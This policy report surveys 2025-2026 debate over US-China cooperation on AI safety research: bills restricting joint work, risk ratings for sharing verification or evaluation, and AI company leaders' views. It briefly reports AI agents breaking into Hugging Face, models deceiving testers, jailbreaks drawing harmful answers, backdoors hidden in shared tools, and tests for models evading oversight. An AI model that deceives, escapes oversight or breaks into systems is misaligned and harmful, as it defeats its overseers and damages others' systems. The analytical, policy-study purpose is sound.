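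The House passed the defence bill, including the act, on 10 September 2025. BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) gave a recent cancer study as an example of what the act would have stopped. Researchers from the National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities had analysed 8,575 tumours to find targets for new treatments.

Universities, publishers and scientists objected to the act. More than 750 scholars signed one letter, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025). Two publishers' associations, STM and AAP (2025), pointed out that the Pentagon itself had called attempts to constrain open research "likely to be counterproductive". House and Senate negotiators left the act out of the final bill that December.

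### The bills of 2026

On 14 May 2026 Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, announced a narrower replacement, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act. It would ban using federal research money to collaborate with organisations on government restricted lists, including the Entity List, or with people associated with them. Collaboration here includes writing papers together, sharing data or software and exchanging results.

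The SIRA Act would not punish researchers for past contacts, and they could still work with unlisted Chinese universities. It has no exemption for safety research, but an agency could approve a project that was essential for a "clearly defined scientific, public health, or national security purpose" and impossible without the Chinese partner. Joint work on verification might qualify, since each country would need to trust the resulting tools.

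The three bills would treat the same safety work quite differently:

| | Hawley's bill | SAFE Research Act | SIRA Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publishing a safety paper online** | Unclear, as published work has no exemption | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Joint research with a listed Chinese laboratory** | Banned | Could cost the American researcher federal grants | Banned if federal research money pays for it |
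| **Joint research with an unlisted Chinese university** | Banned | Depends on the university's government ties and work | Allowed |
| **Giving a listed laboratory unpublished results from a federal grant** | Banned | Needs official permission for five years after the grant | Banned as part of the funded work, without a waiver |

Moolenaar also offered the SIRA Act as an amendment to the defence bill for 2027, as NAICU's *House Moves National Defense Administration Act Forward* reports. The House passed its version of that bill in July, but in October Moolenaar was still calling on Congress to pass the SIRA Act. The House version of the act had six co-sponsors, all Republicans, according to AIP's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026).

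Another 2026 proposal, the No Branch Campuses in Hostile Countries Act, would bar institutions from federal research funding for five years if they accept money from certain foreign governments for work in sensitive fields such as AI, according to New Kerala (2026). A bipartisan Senate bill from August targets adversaries who extract the technical features of closed American models (PolicySoup, *S. 5252 (119th)*, 2026). Neither bill would stop scientists from discussing AI risks.

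### What agencies have done without a new law

Federal agencies have already adopted some of what Moolenaar wants. The defence act for 2025 bars the Pentagon from funding universities' fundamental research with listed foreign academic institutions unless it grants a waiver. The list now has 130 entries, most of them Chinese, and the Pentagon added prominent civilian universities in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit and Report* (2026).

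That August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to examine their foreign collaborations and end the problematic ones. By October the audits had ended more than 80 collaborations, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). The NSF also said in July that it would not let its money fund work with organisations on restricted lists (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

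These decisions probably matter more than the stalled bills to university scientists who depend on federal grants. The Beijing Academy of AI, which hosted the IDAIS meeting on red lines, is on the Entity List, so the NSF's new policy would prevent American scientists from using NSF grants to study those red lines with the academy. The policy would not cover privately funded work or reading the academy's papers.

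### How much the opponents would refuse

De la Bruyère and Picarsic come closest to rejecting all official exchange. They call hopes of cooperating with the Communist Party on AI "a fool's errand" and object to the United States even offering to cooperate. But they also say that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed", which suggests that China could still earn it, though they do not explain how. Liz Truss took a similar position when she opposed inviting China to Bletchley.

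Hawley's bill would ban all technical exchange and also cover many private conversations. Moolenaar and Banks object to fewer activities. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026), Moolenaar wants universities to avoid joint work with Chinese researchers on dual-use technologies that China might use against the United States. His SIRA Act would not restrict government talks, incident notices or open publication.

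Trump wants to protect the American lead but has agreed to discuss AI's dangers with Xi, and McGuire sees value in such discussions. Neither man's position rules out RAND's suggestion of working with China on selected, lower-risk subjects.

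## Proposals to share some kinds of safety research and withhold others

Several groups of researchers have tried to identify which AI safety research the United States could share with China at little risk. They mostly agree that the two countries can discuss regulation, risk management and accidents, and none of them would give China the inner workings of an American model. They disagree most about testing models. Some want American and Chinese experts to do it together, while others consider it one of the riskier subjects for cooperation.

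### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues made the most systematic attempt in their 2025 study. They found that existing guidance on checking foreign partners says little about the particular dangers of AI safety research. They describe four risks of a joint project:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve performance.
- It could advance the rival's capabilities in particular, which matters most to the country in the lead.
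- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to a country's networks, for example, may need to know how those networks work.
- It could give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

If a project produced a technique that helped every developer equally, the American lead would stay the same, but everyone would have more powerful systems sooner.

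The researchers looked for these risks in four fields: verification, evaluation, protocols and infrastructure. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as companies' safety frameworks. Infrastructure means shared tools for safety research, such as testing software or computing power. These are their ratings and main reasons:

| | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
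|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal: it checks claims about systems and does not improve them | Minimal: both sides can agree beforehand on what to check | Minimal to moderate: work on chips may reveal details of hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor and fake compliance |
| **Protocols** | Minimal: they record existing knowledge | Minimal: both sides can keep to what they already know | Minimal: both sides can avoid national security subjects | Minimal: nobody handles the other side's systems, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
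| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate: general tools can also help capability research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools too, but its partners might notice | Moderate: it may reveal details of existing national systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or plant a backdoor |
| **Evaluation** | Minimal to moderate: ways of drawing out a model's abilities add little to existing efforts to improve models | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn those ways | Moderate: tests of hacking or weapons skills require specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing may give a rival access to a model |

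No field received a rating above moderate, and the differences are small. Evaluation is rated half a step riskier than verification in three columns and equal to it in the last. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification and protocols, but they do not advise against cooperating on evaluation or infrastructure.

The researchers compare verification with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector who enters a data centre to count chips might also see its security systems, and a partner who helped write a checking tool could leave in a flaw and use it to cheat. The researchers suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

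Many verification methods barely exist yet, so there is little to share. One example is formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a specification. Engineers have used it on ordinary software for decades, but it does not yet work on language models. The two countries would therefore have to do the research together, as the scientists at Venice proposed.

Protocols carry a political risk. World Trade Organization rules direct countries to use international standards, to stop them from favouring their own companies. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese participants have pushed through standards at the International Telecommunication Union that suit Chinese companies, and China can then require foreign companies to follow them. They consider such abuse exceptional, but American negotiators would still have reason to check draft AI standards for it.

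The study's most important limitation is that it does not weigh benefits. A moderately risky project that helped prevent a disaster would be worth more than a harmless one that achieved nothing. The ratings are also the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The table has no row for alignment or interpretability, so it offers little help in deciding whether to share the unpublished techniques that companies guard most closely.

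The study's figures on American and Chinese co-authorship come from the Emerging Technology Observatory and leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. They therefore cannot show whether scientists in the two countries have worked together less since AI became a bigger political issue. They also do not measure whether the joint papers helped China's AI industry.

Joint work can have large effects on capabilities. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in China, introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI in general. That was ordinary AI research, though, not safety research.

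### Example: a common incident-report form

Notices sent through the new US-China incident channel will need a common form. Godek and Elmgren, who work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, propose a standing body in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The body would agree on definitions, exchange information about risks, set up notification procedures and review incidents. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea.

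The two governments could draft a form for reporting when an incident began, what kind of system was involved, what harm it has done, whether it is still going on and whom to call. The form would not advance AI anywhere, because it would contain no technical knowledge. It would not help China in particular either, since both sides would write it from what they already know.

If the form asked how the system got past its safeguards, a detailed answer might describe a method that a rival could use. The two governments could leave that question out of the first notice and decide later, case by case, whether to answer it.

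A completed form might expose sensitive information, even though a blank one does not. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems through a flaw in widely used software, a full notice would reveal the flaw to Beijing, possibly before American hospitals had fixed it. It would also reveal what the agent could do.

A government could still do deliberate harm by exploiting a flaw it learned about from a notice, even though neither side would have access to the other's systems. It could also insist on a definition of "incident" that left out its own failures. China and the United States might each want to exclude anything involving their own militaries, for example.

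Sharing the form therefore carries little risk, though sharing completed notices carries more. OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so the form should let a government report an incident before it knows the cause. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, another IAPS publication, describes a "lightweight, but formalized" notification system as a relatively achievable goal.

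### Example: a test of hacking ability

If American and Chinese experts built a test like the British institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, the test would not itself make any model better at hacking. Developers might work to raise their models' scores on it, but Bucknall and colleagues expect evaluations to add little to what companies already do to improve their models.

The danger of helping the rival in particular is greater. Testers use elicitation to draw out a model's best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their models' standing instructions. A Chinese laboratory that learned an unpublished technique like this could use it to test its model properly or to make the model a better hacker. The test would also give the laboratory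 a score to aim for and, as RAND warns, material to train on.

A realistic test could also expose sensitive information. If the experts copied part of a real electricity company's network, their partners would learn how that network was built. If the experts invented a network instead, their choice of attacks might still reveal what they knew about real weaknesses.

The chance of deliberate harm depends on what the partners do together. Writing test questions gives neither side much opportunity to cause harm. Running the test on an unreleased American model might give Chinese testers special access to the model and the surrounding computer systems. Bucknall and colleagues doubt, however, that any tampering would go completely unnoticed.

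The two countries could still share parts of this test, such as how many times they repeat an attack, what tools they give the model and how they report uncertain results, while keeping their networks, solutions and elicitation methods secret. Early experiments suggest that testers can run an evaluation in a secure computing environment that keeps the test data private. A joint test of whether models give false or biased answers would avoid most of these problems.

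### Topics that leak little

In *Topics for track IIs* (2024), IAPS researchers Guest and Williams asked what experts could safely discuss at unofficial meetings. They worried that discussions could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI, known as proliferation, and that participants might reveal how capable their country's systems were when their government wanted this kept secret.

Such disclosures can be accidental, because the decision to run a test can reveal as much as the test itself. If an American mentions that her company has started testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, her Chinese colleagues may conclude that its latest model is close to being able to do so. Bucknall and colleagues do not list this risk separately, because their category of sensitive information covers technologies other than AI, but it should be part of any discussion of testing.

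Guest and Williams recommend subjects that people can discuss using public information, such as how to carry out risk assessments and outside audits, how countries regulate AI, and how to stop dangerous systems from spreading to other countries. They note that China has mostly relied on one national regulator for AI, while the United States and Britain have used several, so each side could learn from the other's experience.

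They would also share some technical work that they think adds little to capabilities. One example is multi-agent safety, which aims to prevent accidents when AI systems interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs helped cause a sudden fall in American share prices. Accidents like this can involve systems from several owners, so no single developer can prevent them. The other examples are methods that stop systems from seeking power and methods that detect unusual behaviour.

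Guest and Williams would share technical details of evaluations that test for abilities that help a misaligned system escape oversight. This is a sensible exception, because a government gains little from an AI system that deceives its operators. They concede that many other safety insights would help a rival at least somewhat, and they do not try to say when the benefits would justify sharing them.

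RAND was more cautious in January 2025, suggesting that the "safer bet" might be to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss subjects such as risk management, red lines and incident reporting. It also suggested exchanging lessons on setting up and running a safety institute.

RAND wanted American experts to get to know their Chinese counterparts now, so that the two countries could cooperate later if a serious need arose. Meetings could help with this even if they only repeated points of agreement. But experts who never discuss technical work may find it hard to judge whether their counterparts are good at it.

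Another way to choose topics is to look for existing agreement. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues*, McGlynn, Ding and several colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 policy documents from the two countries' governments and companies, reading them in the original languages and using an adapted version of AGORA, a public archive of AI rules. They looked for overlap in the risks each side described and in its proposals for governing AI, and found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms.

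This method identifies subjects on which talks might be productive, but it does not show whether sharing research on them would be safe. Both governments worry about AI-assisted hacking, for example, but it is one of the worst subjects on which to exchange detailed tests. Public documents may also describe what a government wants others to think it cares about.

### Sharing how to test

Other researchers want cooperation to centre on testing. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs article, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that the United States and China discuss how to look for dangers but withhold the specifics of what they find. The two countries would compare ways of organising red teams, including how to use one language model to attack another, and how to test models that browse the internet or write code on their own.

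Knight and Singer would also have American and Chinese experts discuss wet-lab studies, in which researchers try to carry out laboratory work with an AI system's help. A study might measure whether people with different levels of training can make a compound faster with a model than with published papers alone. The experts could exchange advice on laboratory security and on harmless substitutes for dangerous substances. But Knight and Singer would not let them reveal how they get models to help, or what biological or chemical knowledge would make a model dangerous.

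Their rule for safeguards is similar. Experts could discuss tools that work outside a model, such as content filters and usage limits, but not methods that require access to its inner workings. Chinese developers could use the help. American government research cited by Knight and Singer found that common methods of getting around safeguards drew harmful answers from an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models.

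In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues for what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country should make its own AI safer for its own reasons, without waiting for a binding agreement. The two would share warnings about new threats and good ways of detecting dangerous abilities. He particularly wants them to exchange approaches to testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control.

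Sheehan accepts that knowing how to test for an ability can be close to knowing how to build it, but he would share techniques that improve safety far more than capability. If a method made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Where technical exchanges look too risky, he suggests experts discuss broader approaches to testing.

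The example explains the principle well but would be hard to apply. Nobody can reliably measure a model's safety gain as a percentage, and a 2% improvement in writing essays matters much less than a 2% improvement in designing viruses. Officials would have to estimate a technique's effects on both safety and capabilities before sharing it, since they could not take it back.

Sheehan also offers an answer to people who distrust Chinese promises. Americans could question Chinese experts in detail to find out whether those experts had thought about a danger and knew how to test for it, rather than rely on an official's word that China takes it seriously. This would be better than guessing, though it would not prove that China would act. This approach requires more technical conversation than RAND recommends.

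In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt much of this approach and would share more. They describe testing protocols and red-teaming as "a key exchange" and would also share methods for aligning models and keeping them within safe environments. They also suggest working together on the security of open models, whose users can remove the developer's safeguards.

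MacCarthy and Schonander want regular exchanges of information, not negotiations. They therefore reject Chris McGuire's suggestion that the talks should aim for agreements that constrain AI development, mainly in China and modestly in the United States. They would also leave Chinese access to American models off the agenda. But they would include alignment, which puts them at odds with the more cautious proposals because many alignment methods require access to a model's inner workings. They do not say which alignment methods the United States should withhold.

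Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, makes the strongest case for joint testing. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025), an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, limits cooperation to dangers that cross borders, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. It leaves domestic problems, such as a faulty self-driving car in Shenzhen, to China.

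For these dangers, Castro proposes that researchers share records of incidents and vulnerabilities, then hold joint red-team exercises. He also proposes work on detecting leaked models and preventing people from modifying models to remove their safeguards. Universities or international bodies would run the exercises under strict protections for intellectual property. He says none of this requires trust, but that is doubtful for exercises on biological weapons or hacking, because each side would have to rely on the other not to misuse what it saw.

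### Where each proposal draws the line

| | Would share | Would withhold | Would entrust the work to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and colleagues | Verification research and protocols most readily; some evaluation and infrastructure | Sensitive details, such as how a company protects its models | Scientists, companies and safety institutes, depending on the project |
| RAND | Risk management, red lines and lessons about reporting incidents | Technical safety methods, as a precaution | Officials and experts, including Chinese institutions that do similar work |
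| Guest and Williams | Best practices, some technical methods and tests for evading oversight | Unpublished details of models and their abilities | Experts at Track II meetings |
| Knight and Singer | Ways of organising tests, and safeguards outside the model | Attack tactics, weapons knowledge and methods that need access to a model's inner workings | Experts outside government but close to it, with Britain's help |
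| Sheehan | Warnings of threats and approaches to testing | Techniques that add too much capability for the safety they bring | Governments, with Track II meetings for less sensitive subjects |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Testing protocols, red-teaming, alignment and control methods | Access to American models | Technical experts in government, with senior officials |
| Castro | Incident records, joint red-team exercises and research on containment | Companies' intellectual property | Researchers in academic or international projects |

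These proposals are not fully independent. Scott Singer helped write both the Foreign Affairs article and the Bucknall study, which also has contributors from RAND and IAPS. MacCarthy and Schonander cite both Sheehan and the Foreign Affairs article with approval. The proposals' agreement on incident reporting and risk management is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent studies would be, although their reasons are good.

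### Why they disagree about evaluation

Part of the disagreement comes from the different meanings of "evaluation", which can refer to deciding when to test a model, writing the questions, drawing out the model's best performance (elicitation), or running the test with a partner. Knight and Singer would share advice on how to organise tests but withhold elicitation methods, whereas Castro would have the two sides run tests together. RAND's warning about evaluation concerned the contents of a hacking test, so it does not conflict with comparing how companies decide when to run one.

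Elicitation methods are among the most sensitive parts of a test because they can make a model more capable, but the test also needs them to be reliable. A tester who had never thought of asking a model to reason step by step would have underestimated many models and might have declared a dangerous one safe. If Americans share only advice on organising tests, Chinese laboratories could organise their tests well and still fail to detect dangerous capabilities.

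The better Chinese testers become, the less Americans give away by discussing methods with them, and the more they might learn in return. Knight and Singer write that China lacks comparable technical infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks, but they also report that in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them.

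Chinese scholars object to American plans for testing for a different reason. According to Fudan University's commentary on the May summit, China can exchange evaluation methods, red-teaming practices and incident reports, but only as an equal, and it cannot accept one country's test results as an international standard. CAISI's assessments of Chinese models give Beijing some reason to worry that "shared" testing would mean Americans inspecting Chinese products.

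A joint exercise could avoid some of these problems by using a model that anyone can download, so that neither side would need access to the other's secret systems. The international network of safety institutes did this with Llama, and the leading Chinese models would also be suitable. The testers would still see each other's methods, so it would be wise to begin with the tests Guest and Williams favour, which are tests of whether a model tries to escape human oversight. Sorting tests by the ability they measure seems more useful than approving or rejecting evaluation as a whole.

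### Where Bessent's offer falls

The Straits Times reported Scott Bessent's November offer to exchange "best practices" for testing models. The offer is closest to MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal, which also focuses on testing before release and relies on the official dialogue.

If Bessent meant the way companies organise their tests, the exchange would count as work on protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as minimally risky in every respect. Knight and Singer would approve, and even RAND would probably have little objection. If he meant the tests themselves and the methods for drawing out a model's abilities, he was offering something Knight and Singer would withhold. Under either reading, he did not go as far as proposing the joint exercises that Castro wants.

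According to the same report, Bessent did not mention verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the two safest fields for joint research. He may have left it out because governments mainly need verification when they have an agreement to enforce, and Washington has not proposed one that would limit AI development.

Any exchange of testing practices would also need both technical experts and officials with political authority. Knight and Singer say the Geneva talks failed in 2024 partly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people who know most about testing in both countries often lack political authority, and the officials with authority cannot evaluate advanced models themselves. In Washington, no single institution clearly controls model evaluation.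 Bessent and He Lifeng have the authority to approve an exchange, but they would need testers from bodies such as CAISI and the Shanghai AI Lab to carry it out.

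## What leaders of AI companies have argued

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both called for some cooperation with China on AI safety, but neither has publicly offered a Chinese laboratory an unpublished technique. Altman invited Chinese researchers to help with alignment in 2023 and has since said less about research. Amodei has pressed for tighter chip controls since at least 2024, and in 2026 he also listed safety agreements that Washington might seek with Beijing. Leaders' views on chips, or on slowing AI down, do not reliably indicate their views on sharing research. Amodei, for example, wants to deny China chips but also wants companies to publish safety methods that anyone can copy.

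### Sam Altman

Altman spoke by video to the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of AI in June 2023. He said that China had some of the best AI talent in the world, that alignment needed the best minds from everywhere, and that he hoped Chinese researchers would contribute greatly to it. As a first step, he wanted scientists to be more open about technical progress in safety. He said that researchers who discovered a new safety problem should tell others for the common good, while respecting intellectual property.

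Altman's invitation went well beyond discussing risks, because he wanted each side to share knowledge with the other. But the exception for intellectual property could cover most of what OpenAI had not already published. Under that exception, a company could warn everyone that its models had learned to deceive their testers without sharing its solution.

In a Washington Post essay of July 2024, Altman described a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI. He called for a coalition of like-minded countries led by the United States, with better security at AI laboratories, more data centres and clearer rules on exports and foreign investment. He also wanted new international safety norms, which he wrote would require the United States to engage with China and maintain a dialogue. The essay presented China as a government to negotiate with, no longer as a source of alignment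 research. That same month, OpenAI began blocking programmers in China from connecting to its models, which it had never officially offered there.

Altman has been less consistent about chips. In August 2025 he told CNBC he doubted that export controls would work, since China could build its own factories or find other ways around them. In the October 2026 commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's support for the controls with OpenAI's retreat from them.

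The Hugging Face break-in seems to have changed Altman's tone on slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls him a leading proponent of acceleration, but he said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He told a podcast that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities. In September he agreed with Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. When Trump rejected a slowdown, Altman replied indirectly that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman was presumably hoping for a deal between Trump and Xi, but none of these remarks dealt with sharing research.

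### Dario Amodei's case for a lead

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain and limiting its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped that even its rivals would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

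Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for controls on chip exports to China in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in January 2025. He expected that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting them. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that he wrote the essay because people who had not followed the field had misunderstood DeepSeek's low costs, which continued an existing trend. He also wrote that he did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries and did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

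In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Amodei argued that stopping AI development was unrealistic because authoritarian countries would carry on. But if chip controls delayed those countries by a few years, he argued, democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. This resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument from lead time.

Anthropic set out its fullest position on China in *2028* (2026), the day after Trump arrived in Beijing in May 2026. *2028* argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in its chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic also says it supports dialogue on safety with Chinese experts "when possible". The dialogue it describes is mostly discussion of risk, such as identifying shared challenges and developing ideas for reducing risks.

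Anthropic also argues that productive engagement is most likely when the American lead is large, as Scott Bessent would a month later. Anthropic's reason is that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments become reluctant to regulate. This plausibly explains the leader's behaviour, but not why the country that is 12 to 24 months behind would agree to restraints without receiving something in return.

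In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing believe it had little time left to act. He cites a warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it succeeded. If so, a growing lead could make the safety talks more urgent and harder to hold.

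### What "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposes for China

Amodei published his best-known essay on the subject on 12 September 2026. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. By 2026, he wrote, models had become a "gold mine of insight", AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement), and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could therefore greatly reduce the danger.

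In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

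He describes several levels of cooperation within the third step. Together, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) report the proposals in the left-hand column below. The right-hand column is an estimate of what each side would have to disclose.

| Proposed agreement | What each side would probably reveal |
|---|---|
| A ban on using AI to help make biological weapons | Little, beyond evidence that its developers refuse such requests |
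| Tests of powerful models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks | Little if each country uses its own tests, much more if they use the same ones |
| A global standards body | How its companies organise their safety work |
| A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement | How far AI is automating its laboratories' research, which is a closely guarded subject |

Amodei thinks a broad agreement to slow AI development would be much harder, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat. According to Kumari, Amodei wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that cheating would not give the violator an "existential military advantage". A ban on helping terrorists make viruses could be narrow enough, even if nobody could verify compliance perfectly.

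None of these proposals for coordination requires an American company to explain how it aligns its models. Pre-release testing is the most likely to lead to an exchange of methods, because a Chinese promise to test for biological risk means little if the tests are poor.

In the same essay, Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and remote use of overseas data centres, and better protection against the theft and copying of models. The Indian Express reports that he thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later.

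Amodei fears a Chinese lead partly because he thinks Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He treats this as a reason to stay ahead. But if American companies know how to prevent those risks and Chinese companies do not, it is also a reason to share their methods. Amodei could reply that some of the methods would help China catch up, or that Chinese companies would not use them, but he would then need to say which methods he meant.

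In November, he restated the third step more directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety but keep its export controls. The September version had mentioned only authoritarian governments, without naming China. He also applauded the incident channel that the White House had announced. Most of the new essay is about American legislation. He now wants Congress to limit the speed of AI self-improvement, which would be a domestic version of the most ambitious rule he had suggested for the two countries.

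### Demis Hassabis, Jack Clark and Jensen Huang

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been more interested in international scientific bodies than in a coalition. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that governments should start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research. He wanted an AI safety equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, to follow eventually, and perhaps one day a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

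The International AI Safety Report is now a form of the first of these. The second would go much further than anything Amodei has proposed, because scientists from different countries would do safety research together and share the results as they went. Whether it would help with sharing safety research with China depends on who could join. A CERN for American allies would resemble the existing network of safety institutes with a larger budget, while one that admitted Chinese scientists would need rules about what they could take back to China. Hassabis also supported Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto.

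Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, addressed the UN Security Council in July 2023, at the same meeting where China's ambassador spoke about being able to stop AI systems. Clark argued that governments should not leave AI to private companies and should be able to test models themselves for dangerous uses and safety flaws. That would give officials in different countries something technical to compare, but Clark did not recommend that governments share their tests with each other.

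Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has spoken mostly about chip sales. In 2025 he called the export controls on China a failure and praised Chinese open-source models as a catalyst for global progress. Wide use of open models can help safety researchers, who can examine them freely.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 verified signatories, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

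The open letter's signatories asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. They reasoned that governments and companies might one day need more time, but that competition made it hard for any of them to slow down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories wanted Washington to prepare for future coordination, and he would have gone somewhat further.

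The request does not name China, but its signatories wrote that "each company—and country" was under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They also wanted tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. According to Anthropic, China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories pursuing the most advanced AI, so an effort that permanently excluded China could not pace the whole frontier.

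Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the political climate may have influenced the signatories. Over the previous two months, the Trump administration had restricted several new American models, and Anthropic had suspended two of its own for weeks to comply with export controls. Leaving out China may also have made it easier to collect signatures from people who disagreed about it.

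A later report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It separately recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on similar guidelines and on verification technology. IFP's proposals would turn the letter's general request into an exchange of risk-management practices with China. If the two countries developed the verification tools together, that work could also become the kind of joint research that IDAIS scientists asked for in Venice.

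### What the companies do

American companies share safety research with China mostly by publishing it. Anthropic open-sourced Petri, its software for automatically testing how models misbehave, in October 2025. Amodei calls this part of a "Race to the Top", in which a company publishes its safety innovations and competitors adopt them. He is mainly thinking of American competitors, but Chinese companies could adopt them too.

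Chinese companies share less safety research in return. Anthropic says that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any results from safety evaluations, and that none published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and its figures don't cover private testing. If the figures are right, American researchers might learn a good deal from exchanging testing practices, at least about what Chinese companies have not tried.

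In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world from using its models if their majority owners are headquartered in China or another restricted region. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive who testified to the Senate that December, said Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have imposed such a restriction. Under the rule, a Chinese group can no longer buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. But the rule applies to whole companies rather than particular uses, so a safety team at a Chinese-owned firm that wanted to compare its model's behaviour with Claude's would also lose access.

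In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety evaluations on the other's models and published the results. No comparable exchange with a Chinese company is publicly known. Anthropic wants American laboratories to share more technical information with each other and with the government to help catch Chinese companies copying American models.

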